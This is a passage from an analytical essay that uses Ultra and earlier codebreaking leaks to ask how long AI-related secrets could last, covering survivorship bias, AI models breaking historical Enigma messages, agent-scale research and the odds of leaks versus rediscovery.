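During the First World War, Room 40 of the British Admiralty read German naval messages. Churchill described some of its work in his 1923 history of the war, and the German navy, which now knew how badly its codes had failed, adopted Enigma three years later. In May 1927 the British government read out decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, and the Soviets switched to a system the British could not read. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had run the American codebreakers during the Washington naval conference, revealed their success in a bestselling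 book, and Japan improved its codes.

People who knew these secrets revealed them within about ten years, either for political advantage or in a book. They did so in peacetime, which supports the idea that wartime discipline mattered. But wartime discipline can't fully explain why Ultra stayed secret for 29 years after the war. British officials who remembered the earlier mistakes were probably determined not to repeat them.

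Someone who judges secrecy by Ultra alone leaves out these cases, along with projects that never produced anything worth hiding, so secrecy looks easier than it is. Leaving out secrets that are still hidden has the opposite effect. Suppose governments start 100 secret programmes. Sixty fail or leak early, 20 last for decades before becoming public, and 20 are still hidden. A historian who studies only the famous successes would find that all 20 lasted. One who also counted the failures and leaks would find that 20 out of 80 lasted, or 25 percent. The true figure is 40 out of 100, or 40 percent, but neither historian could know about the 20 that are still hidden.

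Like Ultra, the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945 happened only once. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) studies that attempt, and Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in it both the difficulty of learning from one case and possible biases in the historical record.

Ultra proves that a large organisation can read a powerful enemy's messages for years without the enemy finding out, but a single case can't show how often such attempts succeed. Hatz finds that comparisons between even very different technologies can be useful because they provide concepts and warnings about what may not work. By that standard, Ultra is more useful as a source of ideas, such as cover sources, and as a warning to potential victims than as a forecast of how long an AI secret would last.

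### Whether AI makes secrecy easier

A defender of the comparison could reply that AI removes Bletchley's greatest weakness, which was that thousands of people had to know something about the secret. If AI can do their work, far fewer people can give it away.

Laird points out that a bombe couldn't choose a new target without human direction, but GPT-6 Astra picked its target from a list of unsolved Enigma messages. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, relays an account of how Carter Leffer asked the model to see whether it could break any of the wartime messages listed on a historical website. Astra chose the most promising one and suspected that its text was related to that of another message on the site. After trying many approaches, it guessed that the message contained a repeated place name, Rosenow. It wrote its own Enigma simulator and a software version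 of the bombe, and used the guess to find the key. A researcher who runs the website added that someone had since broken another message, only 63 letters long, with Claude Opus 5.

Breaking one message at leisure, with a modern computer and decades of published research on Enigma, is much easier than reading thousands a day in wartime. But AI can also do work on Bletchley's scale. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bletchley's 9,000 staff would have needed about two weeks to work the same 880,000 hours, assuming 48 hours a week each. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, but using agents instead of staff leaves fewer people who could leak the secret.

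Grimes's formula for leaks, at his lowest rate, gives 9,000 people about a 7 percent chance of exposing a secret within two years, and 50 people about a 0.04 percent chance. The British didn't have the advantage of such a small staff, and AI could strengthen that advantage by watching the remaining staff for signs of spying.

Small groups also leak. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working privately on problems related to Navier–Stokes, with help from several AI models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. According to Willison, they soon heard that a rumour had reached OpenAI that Anthropic, where Alpöge works, had solved a major open problem. The rumour was garbled, since this was not an Anthropic project, but it had reached a direct competitor within weeks. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI then adopted their approach. Scientific American reports that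 OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, saying that its model had solved an earlier step independently by totally different means. Whoever is right, two people had failed to keep their progress quiet, although, like many AI researchers, they were not trying to protect a state secret.

A smaller group is also easier for a foreign intelligence service to target, and each member is likely to know more. A clerk at Bletchley who turned traitor could usually reveal only one part of the operation, but someone who directs thousands of AI agents may be able to copy the instructions, methods and results for the whole project.

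Automation helps rivals as well. If one person with an AI model can do work that once took a large organisation, many more people can attempt it. Suppose that before AI, 9,000 people know a secret and rivals have a 6 percent chance of rediscovering it each year. The secret has about an 82 percent chance of surviving two years (0.93 × 0.94 × 0.94). If AI reduces the number who know to 50 but raises the yearly chance of rediscovery to 50 percent, the chance of surviving two years falls to 25 percent, even though a leak is very unlikely. The 50 percent is only an illustration, but the secret would be safer than before only if the yearly chance of rediscovery stayed below about 9 percent.

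A state might meet that condition if it used a model its rivals couldn't match to find an obscure weakness in a cipher. A few people could run the attack, check that it produced readable messages, and pass the contents to a handful of officials. That secret could be even better protected than Ultra. Automation would help much less in hiding a general lead, because its owner has to use the AI across a company or a government to get its full value, and the people who use it every day will notice how good it is.
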